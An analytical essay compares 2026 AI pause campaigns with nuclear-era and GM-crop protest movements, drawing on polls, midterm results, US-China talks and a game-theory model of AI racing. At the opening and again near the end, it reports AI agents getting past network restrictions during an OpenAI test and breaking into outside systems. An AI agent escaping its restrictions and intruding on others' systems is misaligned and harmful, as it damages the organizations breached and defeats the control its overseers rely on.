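In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, got past network restrictions during a test at OpenAI and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, published by the Brazilian magazine Veja, reports that OpenAI's agents also entered an Australian government portal and several American government pages, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. These incidents turned a theoretical danger into a real one, though few people can have felt their effects directly.

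Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, affect many more people. Critics say they are noisy, raise electricity bills and create few jobs. But PauseAI's supporters mainly fear human extinction, and a quieter data centre would not reduce that risk. The test-ban campaign had the same problem, because in 1963 governments got rid of most of the fallout but kept testing. A government could calm anger about data centres by moving them or making companies pay more for power, while still letting the companies develop more capable systems.

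Polling favours campaigners. In an AP-NORC survey from late September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64 per cent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was developing too fast.

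In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55 per cent said slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad one. Asked to choose, 73 per cent thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Support for the nuclear freeze had roughly reversed when pollsters added that the Soviet Union would be ahead. The AI poll did not ask people to accept a Chinese lead, so support for a slowdown may be just as conditional. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Irreplaceable's call for a freeze until there are rules is closer to that opinion than a permanent ban would be.

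### Who can say no

The difference in ownership may be the most serious. Reagan needed Congress to vote money for the MX every year, so opponents could limit the missile by withholding the money. Congress does not need to approve an AI company's next system. Opponents would have to pass a law to stop it, which takes a majority in the House, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and a president who will not veto it. Delay in Congress therefore helps the companies, whereas it hurt the MX.

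President Trump has refused to slow development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Pointer (2026) notes in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that in September the major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews. The accord requires no pause. It might reassure some moderates, as NATO's offers were meant to, though there is no evidence that the White House wanted it for this reason.

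Local governments do have something like Congress's power over the MX, since a developer usually needs their permission to build. On 3 November voters favoured restricting data centres over allowing them in 40 of 41 local contests, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that the measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes, and that other trackers counted the results differently.

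The closest nuclear precedent for local opposition to data centres is the suburban protest against missile defence sites, which moved most of the sites away from cities and, through Congress, helped to shrink the system. Analysts expect some data centre projects to move to other states. Local refusals would slow AI itself only if they became so common that companies ran short of places to build, or if they led Congress to act.

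### The November elections

In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Democrats who had campaigned partly for a moratorium on new data centres also won the governorships of Texas and Georgia.

Pollsters disagree about how much AI mattered in the 2026 elections. An NBC exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at one per cent. These results are compatible if many voters care about AI but hardly any put it first, a difficulty the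 Freeze campaign also faced.

Two networks funded by technology money spent heavily on the midterms to influence AI regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, funded partly by Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Its higher success rate means little because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

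Both networks promote AI and neither wants to stop its development, so a victory for Public First is not a victory for PauseAI. Missile manufacturers did not fund the Freeze campaign's candidates.

The case of Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, is better evidence that politicians fear voters on AI. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him, and he still backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. He had something to lose by disappointing them, as a senator does when voting against a weapon built in his state.

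The new Congress can investigate companies without the president's signature, and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Any law slowing AI development would still have to get past Trump. Sixteen days after the elections, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He added that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed care. Reagan's tone in 1982 also changed before his policy did, but it changed much more.

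### Allies and China

West European governments had influence over the Euromissiles because NATO needed to base the missiles in their countries. An American company can train a new AI system in the United States without British or German permission. The London marchers in February therefore took their demand to the companies, walking from OpenAI's office to Google's and Meta's and asking the chief executives to support a pause publicly. No allied government appears to have told the US government that voters in its country would not accept further AI development.

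The relationship with China has changed more. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 19 November Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should coordinate to keep AI "under human control". The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Disputes over American restrictions on advanced chips remained, and the two men were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

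Khrushchev's halt to testing in 1958 put pressure on Eisenhower because the Soviet Union had actually stopped. Xi has called for safety and cooperation while also promoting Chinese open-source AI abroad, but China has not paused its most advanced work. If it did, Trump would lose his main argument against slowing down. Western protesters can do little to make China pause. Western anti-nuclear protesters had no vote over Soviet leaders either, and their ideas had little effect in Moscow until a receptive leader took power.

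Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask when two rival states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model a state either pauses, which makes development safe, or races, which brings a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe for everyone. A simplified version shows why the size of the catastrophe matters. Two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 1, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races always beats one that pauses.

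- If both pause, each has an even chance of the prize, which is worth 0.5.
- If one breaks the pause, it has an 85 per cent chance of the prize and a 15 per cent chance of the catastrophe. This is worth less than 0.5 if the catastrophe costs more than about 2.3 times the value of the prize.
- If both race, the risk of catastrophe is the same as when only one does, but each has some chance of winning.

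In this version, a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. Each would accept a joint pause if it feared the catastrophe enough, but only if it trusted the other to keep to it. The full model also allows for unequal rivals, in which case the weaker one may gamble on racing while the leader pauses.

On this account, campaigners could help by making officials take the catastrophe more seriously, but they would need to do so in both capitals. Roussel and colleagues think governments' sense of the danger is growing, though they concede there is little room for a moratorium so far. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

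### Checking compliance

SALT I worked without inspectors because satellites could count silos, but satellites cannot photograph AI software. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and many of them treat verification as a central difficulty. AI systems also change quickly, and the same system may have civilian and military uses.

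Some of the researchers she reviews propose counting the chips that developers need, as inspectors account for uranium. Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, and the data centres that hold them are large. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and once a company releases a finished model, anyone can copy it. Mauricio Baker, in one of the reviewed studies, argues that verification could become as manageable as it is for nuclear weapons if governments developed the methods in advance. Seismologists did roughly this for the test ban, and campaigners could usefully press governments to fund the work now. Trump would have good reason to refuse a treaty that neither side could check.

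### Crops or bombs?

Nuclear weapons may be the wrong comparison for AI. Charlie Harrison, who estimated the influence of protest on nuclear policy, wrote a longer study of genetically modified (GM) crops in 2023, for which he also surveyed six historians. Protesters in Europe succeeded against GM crops even though private companies owned them. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 46 to 65 per cent in France. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and the big supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. The European Union approved no new GM crops from 1999 to 2002.

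Harrison found no demonstration of tens of thousands of people behind this result. Small groups got a lot of publicity, and Green parties sat in several governments. If he is right, an AI pause campaign could succeed despite private ownership and small crowds.

But mad cow disease had alarmed Europeans about their food in 1996, and could have made ministers more cautious about GM crops even without protests. The crops also offered shoppers few obvious benefits, and a supermarket could drop them cheaply. Harrison thought a boycott would not stop AI companies, which were losing money on their products and building for the long term. He expected a pause to be difficult in the short run, mainly because campaigners had no political allies in power.

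Two of Harrison's judgements from 2023 now look dated. He thought the AI industry was spending less on lobbying than the more than $140 million biotechnology companies had spent in the United States between 1998 and 2003. Leading the Future alone began the 2026 campaign with commitments of $140 million. But campaigners now have allies, at least for regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, have both called for federal action. Harrison also thought a shocking event might turn public worry into a movement, and the July break-in may prove to be one.

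Critics of Harrison's comparisons reply that AI is worth far more money than seeds or aerosols, that governments think it essential to competing with each other, and that experts disagree about the danger. Hatz reports similar objections to the nuclear analogy. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, whereas AI's gravest harms are still predictions. In surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extinction-scale disaster at 10 per cent or more. Those figures are alarming, but about half or more of the researchers put the chance lower.

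The test-ban campaign did not have expert consensus either, because scientists disagreed about how harmful fallout was. But campaigners could point to strontium-90 in milk, a physical trace of the danger that any laboratory could measure. AI pause campaigns have no equivalent, although repeated break-ins by AI agents may come to serve the same purpose.

Hatz thinks the nuclear analogy is useful even where it fails, because researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence from it, learn from past mistakes and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. This is a good reason to study nuclear treaties, but it does not show that marches would work on AI companies, a question her review does not cover. Private ownership of the technology matters more to that question than to treaty design, because it determines whom the marchers have to persuade.

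### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work during the summer and early autumn of 2026, and OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. Campaigners had been asking for a pause since 2023, so they might claim some of the credit.

The order of events gives little support to the idea that the campaigns caused the pauses. The pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own systems had broken into other organizations' computers. By then the largest recent British march had drawn a few hundred people, and the American walkout and the November rallies had not yet happened. Yeni Şafak's report on the second London march suggests that the incidents also brought people out to protest. Danger therefore probably explains both the pauses and much of the protest, more directly than fallout explained the 1958 test moratorium.

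Campaigners may have influenced the companies indirectly through their staff. In July employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and by September company leaders were also calling for a slowdown. Employees can put pressure on an AI company that marchers cannot, because the company would struggle to replace its staff. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, abandoned a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many employees objected. Some employees may have taken their ideas from campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause and gathered over 30,000 signatures. Others had seen the agents' behaviour at work and did not need campaigners to warn them.

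Even if campaigners did influence the companies, a voluntary pause is fragile. One protester outside OpenAI in November, a former software engineer, said that if Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI would take the lead, and that the same was true of the United States and China. The 1958 test moratorium, which involved only three governments and had no treaty behind it, lasted less than three years.

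The best evidence of why the companies paused would be their internal messages from July to September. Campaigners would have a strong case if executives wrote that polls, the threat of legislation or protests had persuaded them to stop work they thought safe enough to continue. If executives discussed only the break-ins and how to contain the agents, the pauses owe little to protest. A future case could be easier to judge if a company paused under public pressure when its own systems had caused no such incident, because danger inside its laboratory could not explain the decision.
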